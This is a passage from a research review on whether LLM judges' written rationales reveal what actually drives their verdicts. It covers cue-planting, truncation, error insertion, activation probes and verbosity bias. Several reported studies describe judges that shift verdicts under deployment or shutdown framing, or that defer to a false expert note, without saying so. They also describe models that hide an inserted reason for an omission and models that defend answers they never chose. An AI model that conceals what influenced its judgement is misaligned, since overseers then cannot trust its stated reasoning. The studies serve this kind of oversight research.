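*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of a reasoning-first judge. The cue was a sentence in the instructions about the verdict's consequences. In one condition, low scores would cause the model under evaluation to be retrained. In another, low scores would cause it to be shut down, and in a third, high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The judges marked the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under each of these conditions and a neutral one. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, writes a long reasoning trace before its verdict.

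The largest change was for subtly harmful responses. This judge marked 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment, a fall of 9.8 points. Gupta and colleagues searched all 4,560 of its traces from the three conditions for words about retraining, shutdown, deployment, stakes in general or strategic hedging, and found none.

This is the best evidence that reasoning first doesn't guarantee disclosure, although the evidence that the cue shifted verdicts is weaker than the evidence that the reasoning traces didn't mention it. The effect varied considerably, and for the same responses the threat of shutdown lowered the unsafe rate by only 2.3 points. Gupta and colleagues argue that leniency was systematic because 58 of 72 comparisons showed it, but their count includes comparisons with no change. The conditions also share a baseline,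 so one unusually strict neutral run would make several comparisons look lenient. Where a shift was only noise, the trace had no influence to mention. The cue was also a sentence about consequences, which differs from a label attached to one of two answers.

Newer judges sometimes disclose a cue openly. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that assess whether an AI agent completed a task, such as moving customer records into a database. The judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, can query the database or run code before they decide. The cue was a false note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had got right without it.

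In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 records had arrived correctly, noted that the expert disagreed, and failed the work, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The verdict is wrong, but the rationale faithfully discloses the reason for it, which lets a reader catch the mistake.

In a more troubling case, the task was to edit a large file using three distinct, non-empty macros (short recorded sequences of commands). While investigating, the judge guessed that the "pre-screener" had objected to two trivial macros, but it also noted that the work met all the stated criteria. In its final reasoning, as printed, the judge lowered the score from 100 to 88 on the grounds that the macros weren't meaningful enough, which the task had never required, and it didn't mention the pre-screener. Only someone with access to the whole investigation could see where the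 objection came from.

Brown and colleagues sorted the wrong verdicts by how the judge reached them. In 67% of Sonnet's wrong verdicts and 75% of Opus's, the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the note. These figures aren't acknowledgment rates, because a judge can defer to an expert without saying so. Language models did the sorting by a three-way vote, with Opus 4.7 as one of the voters and the tie-breaker, so Opus was partly classifying its own mistakes.

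Some cues that swayed older judges have little effect on current ones. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each gave a short explanation before its verdict. They counted a judge as biased only if a cue clearly changed more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond the changes caused by repetition. By that rule, none of the five was biased by famous model names attached to the answers, or by a claim that up to 90% of people preferred one of them. Unlike the Marioriyad prompt, however, theirs told the judges to ignore the names. Invented citations and emotional language still swayed 2026 judges about as much as older ones.

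Lukassen and colleagues analysed the verdicts rather than the explanations, so their work shows which cues still affect verdicts but not whether judges mention them. Two of their judges also reasoned in a hidden trace first, so their visible explanations were only part of what came before the verdict. The most direct test would swap the labels, use a current reasoning-first judge, and count how many of the changed verdicts came with an explanation that mentioned the label, but none of these studies does all three.

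### Why silence is hard to interpret

A judge that never mentions a cue may be unable to report it, or may be able to report it but not do so. In the first case, the label could change the model's computation without producing a reason the model can state, much as a shopper may pick an item because it is at eye level and sincerely praise its quality. In the second case, the omission could come from what models learn about good evaluations from human writing and training, since good evaluations don't usually include reasons like "I preferred it because it was labelled 2025". The Marioriyad prompt encourages the omission by asking for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", which is about the response rather than the judge.

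If the judge can report the cue but doesn't, a prompt that asks about influences as well as merits might get it to. If it can't, no prompt will help, and the experimenter has to rely on interventions such as swapping labels or editing the judge's reasoning. In the macro case, the judge had the cue in its working text but left it out of its conclusion. The DeepSeek traces that don't mention the cue are compatible with either explanation.

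A mention doesn't prove that the judge used the cue, either. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examined rationales from judges including GPT-5.5 that compared answers with and without citations. When judges chose the answer with citations, they consistently described it as better supported or easier to verify, but they sometimes also mentioned the citations when they declared a tie. The paper therefore distinguishes perceiving a cue from using it, and Qwen3-235B's remarks about ethnicity may be another case of perception without use. A cue can also influence a rationale that doesn't name it, which is why *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) measures whether the rationale's wording shifts towards a swapped label.

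### The result depends on who reads the rationales

Counting mentions requires deciding what counts as one. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much this decision matters. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions containing a hint towards a wrong option, such as a professor's suggestion. Young collected the 10,276 cases in which the model changed its answer to match it, and used three classifiers to label whether each reasoning trace acknowledged the hint.

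| Classifier | All hints | Hints from a person the model might want to please |
|---|---|---|
| 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| The same patterns, then a vote of three language models on the rest | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 53.9% |

The classifiers judged the same traces, so the differences come entirely from the classifiers. Among traces with hints from a person, 883 were counted as acknowledging the hint by the combined method but not by Sonnet, and only 2 by Sonnet but not by the combined method. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of all traces with hints from a person. Chance agreement would be about 54%, given how often each method counted a hint as acknowledged.

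Most of the disagreement is about traces like one that mentions the professor's suggestion of B, then gives a separate analysis that also arrives at B. The text patterns count this trace as an acknowledgment because it mentions the professor, while Sonnet does not because the trace presents the professor as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible, since one measures whether the hint is mentioned and the other measures whether it appears as a reason. The stricter reading seems better for judging faithfulness. Every trace in the set comes from a case where the answer changed to match the hint, so a trace that presents B as an independent conclusion probably misdescribes how the model reached it.

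The choice of classifier also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve with the combined method and seventh with Sonnet. Young had no human labels to show which classifier was more accurate.

These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, and a hint that names an option is harder to overlook than a label. Still, Young's lowest overall figure, 69.7%, is far above the near-zero rates for most of the Marioriyad judges, so models do sometimes disclose what influenced them.

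The Marioriyad figures depend on how strictly the rationales were read, and neither paper explains who or what read them. The 2025 paper counted a rationale only if it mentioned the cue as a reason for the verdict, while the 2026 paper counted any reference to the cue. A stricter reader could lower Qwen3-235B's 57% considerably. A more generous reader could raise GPT-4o's zero if some of its rationales praised an answer as "up to date" and the original count left them out. To tell whether the 57% is disclosure or repetition, we would need the rationales themselves, sorted by whether the verdict changed.

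## Experiments that alter the judge's reasoning and watch the score

A planted cue can show that a rationale left something out, but not whether the rationale affected the score. To test that, an experimenter has to change the written reasoning while keeping the question, the answer and the instructions the same. In the earlier notation, this means varying $r$ in $p(s \mid a, r)$ with $a$ fixed.

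Most of these tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They and most of the researchers who later used their methods tested models on multiple-choice questions, so any conclusions about judges are inferences.

### One judgement, cut short and corrupted

Suppose a reasoning-first judge gives the padded salt answer 8/10 after writing four sentences:

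> (1) The answer correctly says that salt lowers the freezing point of water. (2) It makes clear that this works a few degrees below 0 °C. (3) It doesn't mention that salt stops working in very cold weather. (4) Overall, it is correct and thorough, with one small gap.

In a truncation test, the experimenter deletes everything after a chosen sentence and makes the judge give a score immediately. In an error-insertion test, the experimenter replaces a sentence with a false one and lets the judge continue from there. In this example, the second sentence becomes "However, it wrongly says that salt warms the air." These invented scores show what to expect under two hypotheses.

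| Reasoning the judge has when it scores | Score settled beforehand | Score formed while writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 |
| Sentence 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Sentences 1–2 | 8 | 8 |
| Sentences 1–3 | 8 | 7 |
| All four | 8 | 8 |
| Sentence 1, the false criticism, and whatever the judge writes next | 8 | 4 |

In the middle column, deleting or corrupting the reasoning would not change the score. In the right-hand column, praise raises the score and criticism lowers it.

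Real results can mix the two. A judge might score 8 wherever its reasoning is cut off, then drop to 4 after the false criticism is inserted. It didn't need its reasoning to reach 8, but contrary text can still change its score. Another judge's score might change with each sentence of reasoning but stay at 8 after the insertion, because the judge checked the criticism against the answer and wrote "in fact, the answer doesn't say this". That judge is still using its reasoning, and a good judge should reject a false criticism when it can see the answer.

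Unchanged scores after truncation can also mislead, because a judge that gives nearly everything an 8 will do so wherever its reasoning is cut off. The test therefore needs answers that get different scores from the judge. The right-hand column doesn't prove that the rationale is faithful either, since the filler may have led the judge to write "thorough" in the fourth sentence.

### Truncation and inserted errors in practice

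Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of questions. They summarised each test as an "area over the curve", which is 0 if the altered reasoning always leads to the original answer and grows as more answers change. Four of the eight sets show the range of values.

| Questions | Truncation | Inserted error | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
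| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

In one AQuA problem, the model clearly followed the altered reasoning. It had to find 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%, but the inserted error changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from the error and got 6%, which was not an option, so it chose 4.67%.

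On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy. A score can therefore depend on reasoning that doesn't make it more accurate, so the benchmark gains described earlier can't be used to test whether scores depend on the reasoning.

On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already answer confidently without it. If this carries over to judging, a strong judge will depend least on its rationale when the verdict is easy.

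Newer models behave similarly. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced Qwen3 models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. Its answer changed on about half of the multiple-choice questions but almost never on tasks that asked it to pick a software tool.

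Forced answers are also noisy. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the models briefly switched answers and switched back about three times per trace, so Datta and colleagues counted a change only if it lasted for several sentences. This rule wouldn't suit a ten-point scale. In the right-hand column of the salt example, no score lasts for two consecutive rows before the full reasoning, so under this rule the judge would appear never to have moved from 6. Averaging several forced scores at each cut would work better.

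### Judging is a soft task

AQuA is probably a poor guide to judging. The intermediate results in an algebra problem determine its answer, but a judge that describes an answer as "correct but brief" could reasonably give it a 7 or an 8.

A closer comparison is *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the probability of the model's final answer after each reasoning step. Most of its questions were of kinds where earlier work had found that written reasoning helps little, such as commonsense questions. A steady rise in probability suggests that the reasoning is guiding the answer, while a flat line suggests that the reasoning only explains an answer the model had already reached.

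Ordinary instruction-tuned models ended with a different answer from their initial one in 25% of cases. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning did so in 24%, although their changes were more often corrections. "Distilled" models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's reasoning traces, did so in 65%. A model may therefore produce a long trace without needing it, and a judge in thinking mode may rely on its reasoning no more than an ordinary judge does.

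A flat line doesn't prove that the reasoning was only for show, since a model may consider an alternative and return to its first answer. Nor does it prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted cues, such as a professor's opinion, and examined cases where the cue changed the answer. In some distilled models, reasoning that never acknowledged the cue still raised the probability of the cued answer step by step. In reasoning models, that probability was often high from the start and stayed flat, even when the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. Whether reasoning influences an answer is therefore separate from whether it reveals the answer's cause.

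A padded answer and its plain version have the same content, so choosing between them is a close call. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the model's initial belief was weak, while reasoning left the answer unchanged mostly when the belief was strong. If judges behave the same way, their scores will appear to depend most on their reasoning in close calls like this, where that reasoning is least trustworthy.

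### Following inserted reasoning without admitting it

A judge that doesn't need its reasoning may still give way to a false criticism, and a similar mixed pattern has been found in question answering. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four sets of yes-or-no questions. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers about anachronisms, although the models could mostly answer these questions without reasoning. Inserting an error can show that text is able to change the answer, but not that the model's own reasoning did so.

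The same caution applies to a larger experiment by Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a thought into the reasoning trace that the model should leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists without the insertion, and the rate fell by 56 to 93 percentage points with it, depending on the model and the reason given for the omission.

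The researchers then asked why the item was missing. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, the models disclosed it in 1% to 18% of replies. When the reason was more respectable, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups, the rates ranged from 14% for Qwen3-8B to 71% for Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 35% is probably too low, because the reported totals include a follow-up for every list, and 44% of its lists still contained the item and so had no omission to explain. Among the lists that did omit it, the disclosure rate could have been as high as 63%.

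The result comes from a list-making task rather than judging, but the same problem could affect judges that reason in a hidden trace and then explain their scores to the user. An objection in the trace could lower the score without appearing in the explanation, much as happened with the judge that marked down the file-editing macros.

### Rewording the reasoning or replacing it with dots

In a rewording test, a second model paraphrases the judge's reasoning. If the score changes although the meaning hasn't, the score depended on something in the wording that a reader wouldn't notice. If the score stays the same, the judge may be using the content of its reasoning or ignoring it, so an unchanged score means little without a truncation test. A careless paraphrase can also change the score by changing the meaning, for example by turning "a little thin" into "shallow", a harsher criticism.

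Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and accuracy hardly changed. This is evidence against the phrasing carrying hidden information. But average accuracy could have stayed about the same while some answers became right and others became wrong.

A judge that reasons first also does more computation before it scores, because it writes more tokens. To test whether the extra computation alone explains an improvement, experimenters replace the reasoning with dots of similar length. (Researchers call these dots "filler tokens", but they are unrelated to filler in an answer.) If the judge scores as well with dots as with reasoning, and better than with neither, the benefit doesn't come from the content of the reasoning.

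In Lanham and colleagues' experiment, dots did not improve accuracy and sometimes slightly reduced it. This is evidence against extra computation as the explanation, although a model that has rarely seen long runs of dots may not know how to use them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used the same kind of test to argue that incomplete reasoning can still be faithful, but this test can only show that the reasoning affects the answer.

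### Giving the reasoning to a second reader

Experimenters can also show a second reader the judge's reasoning without the answer it judged, and ask the reader to guess the score. If the reader can't do better than chance, the reasoning doesn't contain enough to account for the score. The experimenters have to remove phrases that give the score away, such as "an excellent answer overall". They also have to hide the answer, because a capable reader could otherwise grade it directly and ignore the reasoning. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that model readers can bypass explanations in this way.

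However, correctly guessing the score from the reasoning is weak evidence that the score depends on the reasoning. A judge that settles on an 8 before writing its justification will write one that fits an 8, so the text would match the score whichever came first.

In a harder version, the reader has to predict what the model will do with a changed input. A reader who sees the rationale "correct and thorough" would expect the salt answer to keep its 8 after someone deletes the two empty sentences. If the judge then gives it a 6, the rationale was misleading about what affected the score.

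*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran this kind of test on question answering. In one condition, GPT-4.1 read GPT-3.5's reasoning and predicted its answers to related questions. It predicted 59% of the answers correctly with the reasoning and 45% without it. GPT-4.1 could decline to guess, and most of the gain came from guessing more often, on 76% of questions instead of 61%. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that making an explanation more fluent did not necessarily help a reader predict the model's behavior.

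### Looking for a verdict before the reasoning starts

The remaining test uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers can train a probe, a small statistical classifier, to predict the model's final answer from the activations just before the model starts to reason. If the probe succeeds, the answer may already be settled.

Cox and colleagues did this with their yes-or-no questions. They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was above 0.9 for nearly every model on three of the four tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. When they then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer, the answer often flipped, and the reasoning sometimes included a made-up fact to support the new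 answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has already decided. A judge's activations contain information about the whole answer under review, and good answers usually get high scores, so a probe could predict the score from signs of quality even if the judge still needed its reasoning to reach a verdict. Flipping the model's answer is better evidence, but Cox and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote, so they were altering the reasoning and the final answer as well as its state before the reasoning began.

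In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied the internal activations of two small judges, Themis and Prometheus, that rate summaries from 1 to 5. They added errors such as wrong names, wrong tenses and misspellings to the summaries, then restored activations from the clean version one part at a time to see which ones brought back the original rating. The early layers encoded the error, the middle layers carried that information to the last position in the prompt, and the rating formed at layer 26 of 32 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The judges gave the lowest ratings to summaries with wrong names or reversed meanings, so they were responding to content as well as polish.

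"Late" here means late in the stack of layers, not late in the reasoning. Vasava and Jiang read the rating from the first position of the output, before the judge had written anything. Their experiment shows that a judge can work out a rating without written reasoning, so the score could already be settled before a judge starts to write its reasoning. The experiment can't show whether a judge that does write reasoning uses that reasoning to score.

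*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) found a large gap between the information in judges' activations and what their verdicts reflect. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look better, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Much of the probe's accuracy came from surface features, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% there. But the probe still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features.

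This probe predicts the human label, whereas Cox and colleagues' probe predicts the model's own answer. It therefore suggests that a judge can reward the wrong answer even when its activations contain information favouring the right one. Mukherjee and Sitaram also changed verdicts by editing activations, but they caution that neither result proves the judge used the information when it decided. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), which uses activations to predict whether a judge will change its choice when the answers swap places, gives the same caution. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that, for judges that score summaries, probes usually agreed with experts better than the judges' own scores did.

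*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried a seemingly simpler approach, looking at the probabilities of the possible verdicts just before a judge that reasons first wrote one. It found them uninformative because the judge had already stated its verdict in the reasoning and then merely copied it. The last step therefore does depend on the text, but testing whether the judge had settled on the verdict before writing the text requires forcing a verdict much earlier.

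### Judges that can argue for either side

Contradictory explanations can reveal rationalisation without any editing of the model's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with no planted cue. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and answered no. Asked the reverse, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, and answered no again.

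Such pairs made up 13.5% of the total for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change of wording may instead lead the model to recall different facts, which then determine the answer. The natural equivalent for a judge is to swap the order of two answers. If the judge picks the first one both times, praising brevity in one order and detail in the other, it is choosing its criterion to suit its verdict.

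In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen models choose between two answers and explain their choice, then thanked them for preferring the one they had rejected and asked for more detail. Nine models almost always objected. The other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 called one answer "unhelpful and repetitive", but defended it as focused and clear after being told it had chosen that answer.

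When the models gave only their choice in the first round, with no reasoning, four of them accepted the mistake significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Written reasoning evidently helped these judges keep to their verdicts, but this result doesn't show how they reached them. The experiment also shows that a persuasive rationale is weak evidence of how a judge decided, since some judges can produce one for whichever answer they believe they chose.

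### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' reasons with those of human experts. It splits the experts' explanations into separate points and measures how many of them a judge's rationale recovers. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the experts' points. Even the best models recovered only about 40%. In one example, the user wanted advertisements under 100 characters, and both models chose the right answer. o3's rationale mentioned that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini's gave credit for emoji and a heading that claimed to respect the limit.

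*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) measured how often a judge's correct verdict came with a rationale that missed the decisive reason. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the rate was 20.5% for GPT-5 without thinking and 11.7% with it. Thinking also lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 15.7% to 12.5%) but raised it for DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 24.9% to 29.5%). Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but that result means little because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference rationales and decided which rationales matched them.

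Neither study tests whether the verdict depended on the rationale. If o3-mini did choose the advertisement because of its emoji, its rationale was faithful but its judgement was poor. A judge could also choose based on length and then give the experts' reasons. These measures show whether the stated reasons are good, but they can't show whether the judge based its verdict on them.

Training experiments add some evidence about the link between a judge's reasoning and its verdicts. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for correct verdicts, the share of its stated reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. During training, it chose the right answer about as often as a judge that was also rewarded for its reasons, but it did worse on JudgeBench afterwards (75.7% against 82.0% for the larger of the two models they trained). *Judging the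 Justification* (2026) points out that this kind of training rewards a correct verdict equally whether it is argued well or badly. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

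## Experiments that give judges padded or empty answers

A judge can base its score entirely on its written reasoning and still reward filler, if the filler leads it to call the answer "thorough". Editing the reasoning can't reveal this, so experimenters have to change the answer itself, by adding words without adding content or by removing content.

### How to separate filler from substance

Longer answers often say more than short ones, so a judge that prefers them may be right. To test for verbosity bias, an experimenter needs two answers with the same content but different amounts of filler. These invented examples alter a short answer to the question about salt on icy roads.

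| Version | Answer | Best verdict against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a few degrees below 0 °C. | |
| Repeated | Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a few degrees below 0 °C. In other words, salty water freezes at a lower temperature than pure water, which is why salted ice can melt in a light frost. | Tie, or the original |
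| Expanded | Winter brings many challenges for drivers, and it is worth considering them carefully. Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a few degrees below 0 °C. This shows how important road maintenance can be. | Tie, or the original |
| Vague | Salt changes how water behaves in the cold, which helps to make icy roads safer for drivers. | The original |
| More complete | Salt lowers the freezing point of water, so ice melts even a few degrees below 0 °C. In very cold weather it stops working, so crews spread sand for grip. | The longer answer |

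Repetition isolates the effect of padding best, because the extra text only restates what the answer already says. Expansion is closer to how language models pad, but a model that expands an answer may add a new fact. The vague version of an answer is as long as the original, so a judge that prefers it can't be responding to length. An experimenter can also remove all the content and leave only, say, a phrase that introduces an explanation.

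The more complete version is a control, because a judge that always chose the shorter answer would otherwise appear immune to filler. The control isn't enough by itself, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score on it.

Automatic graders rewarded filler long before language models became judges. In 2014 Les Perelman of MIT and several students built a program that generated nonsense essays from a few keywords, and commercial grading software gave the essays high marks. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the doubled list in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%), although all three declared a tie when the two answers were identical. With so few answers,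 GPT-4's true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced the LLMBar benchmark, whose adversarial pairs each contain an answer that follows the instruction and a more polished one that doesn't. Some of the polished answers came from a stronger model responding to a slightly different instruction. Judges based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did worse than chance on these pairs, and even the best GPT-4 judge did much worse than expert human annotators.

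### Padding the worse answer, then the better one

*Justice or Prejudice?* introduces CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases, which includes a larger padding experiment on 500 mathematics and science questions with definite answers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers to each question, one clear and coherent and the other less so. A language model then lengthened the less clear answer, with instructions not to go beyond the scope of the original. The study counted how many verdicts stayed the same after the padding, and how many stayed the same when the judge saw the unpadded pair again.

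| Judge | Same verdict after padding | Same verdict on repetition | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 99.8% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 95.2% | 99.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 99.0% | 7.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.7% | 97.0% | 8.3 |
| ChatGPT | 90.0% | 99.8% | 9.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 88.4% | 99.4% | 11.0 |

The differences look modest, but padding could change a verdict only by outweighing a gap in quality. A judge with a mild preference for length would pass this test but choose the padded answer when two answers were equally good. The test also can't detect a judge that penalizes padding, because that judge would still reject the worse answer.

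In October 2026 Lukassen and colleagues reran the test on current judges and added a version in which the better answer received the padding. All five of their 2026 judges crossed the 5-in-100 threshold for bias in that version. Rewarding padding would have made a judge more likely to stay with the better answer, so these judges must have counted the padding against it, although their instructions told them to ignore length.

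The judges may have been right to change their verdict in some pairs. The better answer was better only because it was clearer and more coherent, and padding makes an answer less clear, so the other answer may have become the better one. Still, penalising padding is the opposite of what GPT-3.5 did with doubled lists.

*Justice or Prejudice?* also tested whether two models could find biases in judging prompts. GPT-4-Turbo identified the padding in 90% of cases and Claude 3.5 in all of them, so a model can often recognise padding when asked to look. However, the published figures cover only prompts that contained a bias, so a model that reported padding in every prompt would also score 100%.

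### Some judges lean towards length and others don't

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) is the most informative recent comparison because it includes a control. Soumik ran five judges between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following, then expanded them without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. For the control, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each to about 40% of its length at a sentence boundary.

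On the expanded pairs, the score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A score of +0.40 could mean that the judge chose the longer answer 70% of the time and the shorter one 30%, or that it chose the longer one 40% of the time and otherwise declared a tie. The first three rows show the scores that some simple strategies would produce.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, expanded pairs | Share choosing the complete answer, truncated pairs |
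|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always picks the shorter answer | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Guesses | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

The control matters most for GPT-4o and Claude, because it rules out guessing and a general preference for short answers as explanations for their scores on the expanded pairs. Both chose the complete answer almost every time, so they seem to have distinguished useful length from padding. The Gemini and Llama judges also recognised completeness, but they favoured length that added little as well.

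With 50 pairs, the margin of error on each score is about ±0.28 for a judge that never declares a tie. Claude's −0.12 is too close to zero to show that it preferred the shorter answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's +0.24 is borderline. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero, and the gap between Llama and Claude is too large to explain by chance. Verbosity bias varies by judge, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

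In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, so a judge that chose the longer answer was choosing the one without the intended padding. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so the scores are a fair measure of preference for length but a rougher measure of preference for filler. The paper lists the claim that all five judges preferred concise answers. This contradicts the corrected scores and seems to be left over from an earlier version of the analysis, which scored the pairs by position.

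A judge that resisted padding could still favour other superficial features. Soumik also gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Claude, the judge least drawn to length, had a score of +0.68 in favour of markdown, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.76, while GPT-4o's was +0.10. Two human annotators compared 30 of these pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

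Judges that did well on LLMBar also did not necessarily resist padding. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer in 83.5% of 200 LLMBar pairs, ahead of Claude at 74.0%. Noticing that a polished answer ignores the instruction is evidently a different skill from noticing that half of a correct answer is filler. Soumik tried several ways to reduce the biases, including rubrics and step-by-step reasoning, but none consistently reduced the preference for length across the judges.

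### Why unedited answers can hide the bias

A much larger study seems to contradict these results. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ordinary MT-Bench answers. The correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, and they concluded that verbosity bias was small under the prompt they used.

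All five of Soumik's judges also appear in this study.

| Judge | Preference for longer answer in expanded pairs | Correlation between length and verdict on unedited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer answer when little else differed, but their correlations are no higher than GPT-4o's or Claude's. Two unedited answers usually differ in accuracy, completeness and formatting as well as length, and these differences can outweigh the effect of filler. Regression can adjust for some of them, while padding a single answer leaves everything but length almost unchanged.

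The correlations with length are also suspiciously low. Longer answers often contain more content, as in Soumik's truncated pairs, so even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate at least slightly with length. The near-zero values for all 21 judges may reflect the measure, or the answers in MT-Bench, more than how the judges treat filler.

### Jargon and vagueness

Filler can make an answer sound impressive without making it longer, as when the answer uses technical words where plain ones would do or makes many broad claims that nobody could check. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, jargon, vagueness, list formatting and flattery separately, and compared the models' choices with people's.

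A language model made each pair by rewriting an answer to add more of one feature, such as jargon, and then rewriting the result to remove that feature. The judges compared these two rewrites. If they had compared a rewrite with the original answer, any general effect of rewriting, such as smoother grammar, would have looked like an effect of the jargon. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs, with three votes per pair.

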